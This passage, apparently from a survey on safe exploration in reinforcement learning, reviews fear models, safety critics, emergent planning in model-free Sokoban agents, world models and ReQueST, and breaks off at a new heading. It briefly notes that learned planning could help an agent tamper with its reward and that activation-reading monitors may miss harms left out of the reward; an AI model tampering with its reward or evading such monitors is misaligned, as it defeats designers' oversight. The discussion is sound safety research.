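Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 (the bottom) and 1 (the top), and at each step moves left or right by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but going past either end is a catastrophe and ends the game. A good policy is to move left above a certain height and right below it. The DQN quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it switches to always moving right. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole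 on a moving cart, the DQN eventually has catastrophes at a constant rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a test that recognises a catastrophe after it has happened.
2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent copies the last $k$ states into a danger memory and the earlier ones into a safe memory. The danger memory never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.
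3. A second network, the fear model, trains on batches drawn half from each memory, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output $F(s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within $k$ steps.
4. The agent subtracts this estimate, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the target that Q-learning moves its estimates towards:

$$y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - \lambda F(S_{t+1})$$

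5. The fear factor rises gradually from zero to its full value over the early part of training.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger memory prevents the forgetting, because the fear model keeps training on dangerous states even when the agent rarely meets them. It probably also makes the fear model overestimate the risk, since most states the agent meets are safe. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, sampling catastrophes more often from the ordinary replay memory, but it did no better than a plain DQN.

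In Adventure Seeker, with $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. Cart-Pole needed a longer warning. With a small $k$, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept having catastrophes. For the agents that kept failing, the fear model predicted danger only during the last five moves, when the state was already irrecoverable and the pole could not be saved. Setting $k$ to 20 gave the agent time to react.

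Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to more reward and fewer catastrophes. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN got no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent with fear got more reward but died about as often. They suggest that it may have found a strategy in which dying was worth the extra reward, in which case better prediction would not have prevented the deaths.

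They prove two results about what fear costs the agent. The first assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits danger states with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. Write $\eta$ for a policy's average reward under the original objective, and $\tilde\pi$ for the best policy under a perfect fear model. Then

$$\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon \;\le\; \eta(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \eta(\pi^*)$$

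With the Atari setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, fear reduces the agent's reward by at most 0.005 per step. With $\lambda = 40$, as in Adventure Seeker, the bound is useless once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5%, because $\lambda\epsilon$ is then as large as the highest possible reward. The theorem therefore guarantees little in tasks where the best behaviour stays close to danger.

The second result allows for errors in the fear model. If the agent keeps the original discount factor, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ the average loss in return from using a learned fear model instead of a perfect one is of the order of

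$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the class of possible fear models is. Doubling the examples roughly halves the loss. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes the agent has while it collects those examples.

### Predicting danger without a world model

The fear model is one of a family of methods that predict danger without predicting the next state. Another is the safety critic, which learns in almost the same way as a value function but estimates future violations instead of reward. With $c_t = 1$ if the state at time $t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, it satisfies

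$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1 and episodes end at the first violation, this is the probability that the agent will ever commit one. With a smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, distant violations count for less. A critic that learns this step by step has the same difficulty in the corridor as Q-learning, because its risk estimates also spread back one state per crash. Its advantage is that it can learn from crashes elsewhere.

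In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first let the agent fail where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or with the robot moving slowly. Their method, SQRL, uses this stage to train a safety critic that estimates the risk of each action. On the real task, the agent samples several actions and rejects those whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If none pass, it takes the least risky one. The designer only has to provide a signal that a failure has happened, such as the robot falling over.

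They tested this in three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task, a direct route led between two lava pits and a longer one went round them. SQRL fell in about 1% of the time while learning the new task.
- A four-legged robot had practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent without the critic fell about three times as often.
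- A robot hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. SQRL dropped it least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic did better at the rotation itself.

The threshold affected how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 it walked round the lava, and at 0.2 it went between the pits. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) also found that the threshold mattered in a simple control problem, where SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states correctly only when the threshold was well chosen.

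Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL stays below its risk threshold throughout later learning, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, its practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and every state that isn't yet a failure must offer some action that can avoid immediate failure. A car about to hit someone, with no way to avoid it, violates the last assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues say they did not make these assumptions in their experiments.

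In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) let the agent learn from recorded violations before it starts learning the task. For their navigation tasks, they made the recordings by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. They trained a safety critic and a recovery policy on these recordings. A task policy then learns to collect reward and proposes an action at each step. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead and tries to reduce the risk.

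When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy trains as if its own proposed action had led to the result. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, probably because the task policy could not learn the consequences of the actions it proposed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks. They measured successes per violation, and Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times the next best method's. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was about three times better, though with only three runs per method. Four of the five earlier methods had a critic trained on the same recordings, so the recordings alone can't explain the gain over those four. Splitting the work between two policies seems to have helped too.

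In a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, performance was much worse without pretraining on recorded steps. Reducing the number of recorded steps from 20,000 to 1,000 lowered performance only a little. In this task and a variant with a moving obstacle, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did clearly better than the model-free one. In the navigation tasks, both recovery policies beat the earlier methods.

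In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the agent couldn't get out of it, either because the warning came too late or because the recovery policy wasn't good enough. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ triggers warnings earlier, but if it is too high, the critic flags so many states that it can't separate safe ones from unsafe ones.

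### Does a model-free agent have to crash first?

Recovery RL partly addresses the problem, described by Thomas and colleagues, that model-free learners typically have to meet a danger before they notice it. It gives the agent recorded examples of violations as prior knowledge, so the agent can have a useful estimate of the danger before its own first accident.

But the violations in the recordings still happened. This is acceptable when a robot arm knocks over some blocks, but nobody can record a self-driving car hitting pedestrians in order to train a safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues concede that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", and they propose visiting them where this does little harm. These methods show that not every model-free agent has to crash where crashes do serious harm, but they support the weaker claim that the learning data normally have to include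 violations from somewhere.

A designer can let a model-free agent learn from near misses by measuring how close it is to a violation, for example by its distance from a wall. This takes more prior knowledge than listing the violations, and distance alone doesn't determine whether the agent can stop in time.

How well a warning learned in practice works in a new setting depends on how similar the two settings are. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained agents for 4,000 episodes on a small grid where hitting a moving obstacle did no damage. They used the results to train a classifier to recognise states from which a collision may follow within two steps. They then put new agents on three larger grids. Whenever the classifier detected danger, a handwritten policy took over and made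 the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs.

| Learner | Grid | Ordinary exploration | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Sarsa | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| Sarsa | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Sarsa | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

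The agents also reached their goals more often, so they did not avoid collisions simply by standing still. Sarsa's rates were probably lower because its estimates include the effects of its own random moves, so it learns to keep a greater distance. Collisions fell by 63% to 94%, but never to zero. Entezami and colleagues say that the classifier can miss dangers, and that for many real tasks it may be impossible to build a practice environment this similar or to write a reliable safe policy.

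Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, came closer to zero mistakes. They first trained a safety policy to keep a system near a stable position, along with several critics that estimate how well the policy can do this from a given state. They then froze both and trained a new policy from scratch to reach various goals. The safety policy took over whenever the more pessimistic part of the critics' predictions was too bad. The worst run in a version of Cart-Pole had 27 mistakes during exploration, and the worst run with a simulated drone had 7. Some runs had none.

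These figures don't include the pretraining, and in Cart-Pole the safer agent reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner. The number of mistakes depended strongly on which pretrained safety policy the agent had. In a failed episode that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined, the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the mistake, a sign that they had too little training on those states. The researchers propose, as a next step, that the agent treat such differences as a warning.

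Without such preparation, current model-free learners can still make very many mistakes. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the strong model-free learner DrQ-v2 spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning a car-racing game. It was trained to maximise its return, not to minimise its time on the grass, so inexperience may explain only part of this.

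Much of the field still aims to limit safety violations rather than eliminate them. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two dominant approaches to model-free safe learning. One adjusts a penalty during training until the agent meets a cost limit, and the other corrects each policy update to bring the policy back within the limit. Both normally estimate the cost from the agent's experience, so they detect an unexpected hazard only after it has begun to cause violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero where a violation means a wrecked robot or a car accident, and that model-free research has neglected this case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) pretrains its safety critics but still reports cumulative violations over each 500,000-step run.

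*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero safety violations during training on two simulated robot tasks. A model-free learner proposed actions, and a safety filter checked them. A filter that relied on a learned value estimate still allowed some violations, though far fewer than occurred with ordinary learners. The filter that allowed none used rollouts, checking each action by simulating what would happen next.

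## Can an agent trained without a model still learn to plan?

The safety filter that allowed no violations used a separate component to simulate what would happen next. A large network might learn to do something similar internally, even if it is never trained to predict the next state. If so, the strong claim about model-free learners would be wrong even as a description of how some of them choose actions.

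Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The version used here has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. If failing the level counts as a violation, a level with a box stuck this way is in an irrecoverable state.

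In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an older result. Guez and colleagues had introduced a model-free agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Its network keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and can update this memory several times before each move. The agent rivalled networks designed for planning, coped with levels that had more boxes than those in its training, and solved more levels when made to stand still for a few steps first. A lookup table of values would gain nothing from standing still, because its entries would stay the same. But this evidence was all behavioural, and some mechanism other than planning might have produced the behaviour.

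Bush and colleagues trained an agent of this kind for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. By their definition, which doesn't require a separate world model, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for these three steps inside the network.

### Finding a plan inside the network

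They first guessed what a network that plans would need to represent. For each square, they looked for two predictions: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

To test whether the network held this information, they trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier. Here, it takes the network's 32 activations for one square and computes a weighted sum for each of the five possible answers. With only 160 parameters, it is too small to solve the level itself, so if it predicts well, the activations must already contain most of the answer.

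They measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Accuracy would be misleading, because "never" is the right answer for most squares. For the four directions, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.84 on the agent's movements and 0.80 to 0.93 on the boxes, depending on the direction and the layer of the network. Probes given only the contents of the same square on the board never scored above 0.31. A single square gives little information about the rest of the level, so a fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe a three-by-three patch. The scores were then 0.85 to 0.94 from the activations and 0.33 to 0.42 from the board.

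The network seems to store its plan as directions attached to places on the board rather than as a list of moves. Probes that predicted its actions up to ten steps ahead did only slightly better with the network's activations than with the raw board.

An agent that acts purely from habit could also have activations that predict its behaviour, so the next step was to watch how the arrows appear. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several routes can grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle usually cover fewer possibilities than one long search. Most planners in reinforcement learning search only forward. Sokoban suits the two-way method unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points, but many other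 environments have no obvious end point.

Some of the examples also suggest the network evaluates its routes. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor that it would block, and a few updates later they switch to a longer route. In others, the network sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route. They picked these examples from levels they had designed by hand, so it is hard to say how often the network evaluates a route correctly.

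Firmer evidence comes from testing whether the agent does better with extra time before it acts. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a reward of 1, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. On 200 levels of this kind, the agent solved none when it acted at once, but solved the vast majority when it had to stand still for a few steps first. In a similar set of levels, it needed more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. We would expect this if the agent's search runs backward from the far end and has to reach the entrance before it can affect the first move.

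The same network, trained on the same reward, avoids the trap when it has more time to search. Its failure therefore comes from too little foresight, not from a reward that makes the trap worthwhile. So an agent can enter an irrecoverable state that it was able to foresee, because it acts before it has searched far enough.

### Changing the plan

In the third step, Bush and colleagues altered the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. A probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "never" or "left". Adding this vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ for a square should make the network represent that answer there:

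$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with vectors from untrained probes.

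| Route altered | Vectors from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, but the trained ones did better on average in every case. Similar changes also let the agent solve corridor levels it would otherwise have failed, without extra thinking time.

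These results make a good case that the network plans, at least under a definition that doesn't require an explicit model. There is strong evidence that the plan guides behaviour, but it is less certain that the network evaluates alternatives, since much of the evidence for this consists of selected examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network's internal map of the board works as an implicit world model, which the network searches using a method it has also learned.

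It is unclear how common such planning is. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a network that updates its memory only once per move, and preliminary signs in one with no memory at all. In a small version of Pac-Man, probes for the agent's future path found little. Probes for only the next 16 steps did better, but the researchers weren't sure what the network was representing. All these networks have an internal layout that matches a grid-shaped game, which probably makes this kind of planning easier to learn. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

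These results are consistent with the weaker claim that model-free learners usually have to encounter a danger before they can foresee it. An episode in this version of Sokoban lasts at most 120 steps, so 250 million steps of training amount to more than two million attempts. The agent presumably made many levels unsolvable before it could foresee which moves would do so.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

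The Sokoban results concern a few networks, but the theorem in *General agents contain world models* holds however an agent was trained. It applies to agents that receive a goal along with the current state. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. If the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal up to depth $n$, then its choices determine an approximate model of its environment.

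The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Say we want to know the probability $p$ that braking on a certain road makes a car skid. We give the agent a choice between two goals: brake there 100 times and skid at most $k$ times, or brake there 100 times and skid more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent will tend to choose the likelier one. We then repeat the question with different values of $k$. If its choice switches at around $k = 30$, the probability of a skid must be about 30%. The error of such an estimate $\hat p$ is at most

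$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a depth of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the estimate of a 10% probability can be off by up to about 4.5 percentage points. The estimate of a 0.1% probability can be off by up to 0.47 points, which is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence while acting as if the rare event never happened. *General agents contain world models* also concludes that an imperfect agent may not have to learn low-probability transitions. This is a problem for safety because serious accidents are often rare.

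The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states and unchanging dynamics, that the agent see the whole state and not act at random, and that every state be reachable from every other. The last requirement excludes environments where harm can be permanent, such as one where a vase can be broken. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Sokoban, the game that provides the best evidence of learned planning, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

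Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of these assumptions. His version covers agents that act partly at random and environments that the agent only partly observes. He also proves a result for agents that can achieve a smaller range of goals. The bound for agents that act partly at random is looser and requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Every state must still be reachable from every other.

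Neither version shows that an agent plans. An outside observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, but the agent need not consult it when choosing. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without looking ahead. *General agents contain world models* also proves that if an agent is good only at goals for the very next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal at those goals.

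### What can a designer do with a hidden plan?

A model-free agent that has learned to plan still plans for the reward it was trained on. The Sokoban network looks for routes from boxes to targets because those earn reward. Like any other planner, it would have no reason to avoid a vase if the reward didn't account for it. In principle, learned planning could also help an agent find ways to tamper with its reward.

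A designer can make an explicit planner check each imagined state against a list of violations. A network with a hidden plan has no ready-made place for this check. Bush and colleagues could read and change the plan only after guessing how the network represented it, and in Pac-Man their first guess failed. The plan they read covers only the movements of the agent and the boxes, so a designer who wanted to protect vases would first have to find out whether the network represents them.

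Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much different kinds of access to an agent help an observer predict its actions. They trained four agents on Sokoban. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned world model. The third was the kind of agent Guez and colleagues introduced, and the fourth was IMPALA, an ordinary model-free learner that shows no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict its next five actions and whether it would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The square had no effect on the game or the reward.

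Given only the current state and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan to its input raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, and both agents' plans also improved predictions about the blue square.

The activations of the other two agents improved the prediction of actions only moderately and didn't improve the prediction of the blue square. Chung and colleagues think this is because the square doesn't affect the reward, so the agents may not represent it. If that is right, a monitor that reads a model-free agent's activations could miss the harms that the designer left out of the reward. The moderate gain for actions isn't in itself a sign of planning, since IMPALA's activations gave one too.

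The researchers also tried simulating these two agents. They trained a world model alongside each agent, which the agent never used, and ran the finished agent inside it for five steps. This predicted both actions and the blue square better than the explicit planners' plans had. An observer with an accurate world model can therefore foresee what a model-free agent will do without having to find a plan in its activations.

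To test the effect of inaccurate world models, Chung and colleagues made the models worse in three ways. They shrank the model, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or showed the agent at a slightly wrong position. Predictions of actions generally suffered less when they came from explicit plans than when they came from simulation, probably because an agent running in a poor model meets strange states that it never saw in training. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently better. A plan can accurately show what an agent will do and still leave out an event that the world model fails to predict. In one example from the shrunken model, the blue square vanished from the predicted states and the agent pushed a box through a wall.

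## How does an agent use imagined futures to avoid danger?

A designer who gives an agent an explicit world model can check its predictions directly instead of searching a network for a hidden plan. Most versions of this remedy follow four steps:

1. The agent learns a world model from recorded steps, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Before acting, it takes several candidate actions, or sequences of actions, and uses the model to predict the states that each would lead to.
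3. It judges the predicted states, for example by adding up their predicted rewards or by comparing them with a list of violations.
4. It takes the action with the best prospects, observes the state it actually reaches, and returns to step 2.

The first two steps make up for an agent's inexperience, but not for a reward that leaves out the harm. A world model may correctly predict that a car will be on the grass in two seconds, but the judgement that grass is bad has to come from another source. The methods differ mainly in what that source is.

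### Planning, training and filtering

The most direct use of a world model is to plan at the moment of decision. From its present state $s$, the agent looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat R(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_0 = s,\quad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat T(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat T$ is the world model and $\hat R$ is an estimate of the reward. The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, and then plans again from its new state. Engineers call this model-predictive control. Frequent replanning stops small prediction errors from adding up over a whole journey, but the agent must do all the computing while it drives.

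An agent can also imagine futures in advance, during training. DreamerV2, which Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) build on in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, starts from a stored observation, uses its world model to predict the next 15 steps, and improves its policy on the predicted rewards as if they were real. The trained policy then acts without looking ahead, like Patsantzis's maze controller. Thomas and colleagues adapt this kind of training for safety by heavily penalising imagined trajectories that reach a violation.

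The third option is to keep an existing policy and use the world model only as a filter. The policy proposes an action, the model predicts what would follow, and a backup takes over if the predicted outcome looks dangerous. Recovery RL hands over control in a similar way, but it uses a safety critic instead of a rollout to trigger the switch.

The survey *World Models* (2026) attributes the benefits of imagination to the agent's ability to evaluate a decision without physically acting on it. One recorded trajectory can be the starting point for many imagined ones. The agent can also compare several actions from exactly the same state, which is rarely possible in the real world. The survey calls this exploration risk-free, which is true only of the imagined steps. The agent can still do harm when it collects data for the model or acts on a wrong prediction.

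### Learning how to use an imperfect prediction

Until about 2017, planning with a model worked well mainly where the agent had the exact rules of its environment or could learn them easily. In more complex settings, errors in a learned model built up during a rollout and made the agent too optimistic. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by letting the agent learn how much to rely on its predictions.

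The agent imagines one rollout for each action it could take next. Each rollout begins with that action, and a small network that imitates the agent's own policy picks the later ones. The world model predicts the screen image and the reward at each step, and an encoder network summarizes each rollout. The agent's policy receives these summaries and the output of a model-free network that sees only the current image. Through training, the agent learns which parts of a rollout are useful and which to ignore, and it does not have to pick the rollout with the highest predicted reward.

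Weber and colleagues used Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level unsolvable, to test an agent that imagines futures. The agents saw only images of the board, and a program generated a new level for every episode, so they could not memorise solutions. When it imagined five steps ahead, the agent solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free agent solved less than 60% after a billion steps of training, and a larger one solved 70%. When it imagined 15 steps ahead, the imagining agent solved more than 90%, but ran much more slowly.

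A solution takes about 50 steps, so even the longer rollouts cover only part of it. Weber and colleagues suggest that short rollouts help because they are long enough to reveal moves the agent can't undo, such as pushing a box against a wall. This would mean the agent learns to recognise some irrecoverable states before it enters them.

The imagining agent has a more complicated network than the standard agent, which might have explained its advantage. To check this, the researchers replaced the world model with a dummy that always returned the present image. This agent had the same structure and did the same amount of computation but performed far worse, so the gain came from the predictions. Training the world model required extra experience, fewer than 100 million frames. Even counting those frames, the imagining agent overtook the model-free agents after about 300 million frames.

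They then gave the agent a much smaller world model, whose predicted images soon had missing or duplicated objects. The agent did slightly better than before, which they attributed to chance, though they could not rule out that the noise helped. For comparison, they built a simpler agent that added up the predicted rewards of each rollout and favoured the action with the highest total. This agent was about as successful as the standard model-free one when it used the good model, but its performance collapsed with the bad model.

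The learned encoder makes the agent more tolerant of errors but harder to check. A designer can point to the predicted violation that made an ordinary planner rule out an action, whereas this agent's reasons for rejecting a rollout are spread over the weights of the encoder and the policy. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free network that plays Sokoban well, so skill at the game doesn't require an explicit world model.

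A recent successor, *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), examines when an agent should imagine. Its agent, Agima, reasons in words and predicts images. Agima first learned from examples on two-box Sokoban levels that followed fixed rules, such as imagining a single line of play or always comparing two. Reinforcement learning then taught it when to explore further. All three versions that predicted images improved substantially on separate tests of deadlocks, including four-box levels, which were absent from reinforcement learning, unlike a version that chose its actions without predicting images.

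### Searching a graph of possible states

*Avoiding Negative Side-Effects and Promoting Safe Exploration with Imaginative Planning* proposes a more explicit check. The agent learns its environment's transitions and arranges them in a directed graph of the trajectories it could follow. A person supplies a baseline state, which can be either safe or unsafe. The agent then uses the graph to check whether its actions could later lead to danger. The paper tests this method in two gridworlds and a driving simulator.

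In a graph of this kind, each node is a state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The advantage over separate rollouts is that many sequences of actions pass through the same states. An agent with four actions that looks ten steps ahead has

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible sequences to consider. But if it moves on a grid of 25 cells, and its position is all that matters, there are only 25 × 4 = 100 pairs of state and action. The million sequences are different routes along the same 100 arrows.

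With the complete graph, an agent can find every irrecoverable state by working backwards. It marks all the violations, then repeatedly marks any state whose actions all lead to marked states, until a pass adds no new marks. Each pass examines at most 100 arrows and the agent needs at most 25 passes, so 2,500 lookups are enough. This search covers every horizon, not just ten steps.

In the corridor that took a Q-learning agent four crashes to learn about, the first pass marks state C, the second marks B and the third marks A. The junction stays unmarked because the agent can still go around the corridor from there. After three passes of computation and no crashes, the agent therefore knows not to enter the corridor, provided that its model correctly predicts movement there and someone has told it that crashing is a violation.

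The graph's size advantage over a list of action sequences shrinks quickly once the world contains things that can change. If the 25-cell grid also holds a box, each state must include the box's position, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 states. With four identical boxes there are 265,650 states and 1,062,600 pairs of state and action, slightly more than the number of ten-step sequences. A graph that leaves out the boxes stays small, but an agent can't use it to foresee that a box will get stuck. Preventing side effects often requires the same details that make the graph large.

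Continuous actions cause a further problem, because a steering wheel has infinitely many positions and the graph can't have an arrow for each. A designer could round the actions to ten wheel positions and ten pedal positions, which gives 100 actions. If the car's state is two numbers for location, one for speed and one for heading, and each number has 100 possible values, there are 100 million states and ten billion state-action pairs. Coarser rounding would reduce these numbers, but it could also put a car that can just stop in time in the same node as one that can't.

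An agent that works from images may never see the same state twice. A colour image of 80 by 80 pixels, the size that Weber and colleagues used, contains 19,200 numbers, and a slight change in the light alters many of them. If every image is its own node, routes rarely meet, so the graph no longer saves work. The agent would first have to learn which images show the same situation, and a mistake could make it miss a danger. This is why methods for cars and video games usually sample some rollouts instead of mapping every possible state.

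The proposal's title mentions both side effects and safe exploration, but the graph alone helps only with exploration. Under the definition in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), side effects would remain even if an oracle found the best policy for the given reward. The person's baseline state supplies some of the information that the reward lacks, but one example of an unsafe state gives only limited guidance, because an agent shown a picture of a broken vase still has to work out whether a broken window is also unsafe.

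If nobody supplies that information, planning may increase the danger. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* warns that plans for underspecified goals can have harmful side effects, and that learned planning models may add to this risk.

### Asking a person about imagined danger

People often find it easier to recognise dangerous states than to describe them all in advance. The usual way to learn from their judgement is to have them rate what the agent has done, but then the agent has to enter a dangerous state before anyone can tell it that the state is dangerous. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST that avoids this by having people rate behaviour that hasn't happened.

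ReQueST starts with a world model and a model that produces plausible starting states. It uses them to generate short trajectories, and a person labels each step with a reward. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these labels. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, a planner uses it with the world model to choose actions by model-predictive control.

Random trajectories would waste much of the person's time, since most would look alike. ReQueST therefore adjusts the imagined trajectories to make them informative, and it does so in four ways:

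- It looks for behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. The labels for these trajectories teach it the most.
- It looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model wrongly approves of something, the person can correct it before the agent tries to exploit the mistake.
- It looks for behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds likely dangers to the training data.
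- It looks for behaviour unlike anything it has shown before, whatever the predicted reward.

In a car-racing game, the first kind of query showed the car slowing down at the edge of the road, where the reward model was unsure. The second showed normal driving, and the third showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. The fourth showed the car standing still, so what the method measures as novel doesn't always look interesting to a person. Leike and Reddy report that the usefulness of each kind depended on the task and on how much data the system already had. There was also a trade-off between realistic and informative queries, and the best balance varied by task.

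The first ReQueST experiment used a flat map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right, close to the trap. With methods that learned from its real behaviour, the agent soon found the goal, stopped exploring and never learned about the trap. It crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of tests. ReQueST used queries about imagined states in and around the trap, and with enough queries its agent never crashed, though it reached the goal in only roughly 60% to 80% of tests. In the racing game, where the agent sees only images, ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

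In both tests, a program simulated the user and supplied the labels. A real person might misjudge a blurred or unrealistic prediction. The claim that ReQueST learns about unsafe states without visiting them also applies only to the reward model. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the full paper, acknowledges that the agent may visit unsafe states while exploring to collect data for the world model. It suggests using safe expert demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and adds that the same world model can be reused for any number of later tasks.

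*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) follows the first suggestion. The world model learns from recordings of people exploring three-dimensional scenes thoroughly while avoiding the unsafe parts. People also supply the feedback for the reward model. The paper's only assumption about safety is that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, which is less demanding than requiring a complete list of violations. However, because the recordings avoid unsafe states, the world model has no direct experience of the states that the person most needs to see predicted well.

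### Preferences with reasons

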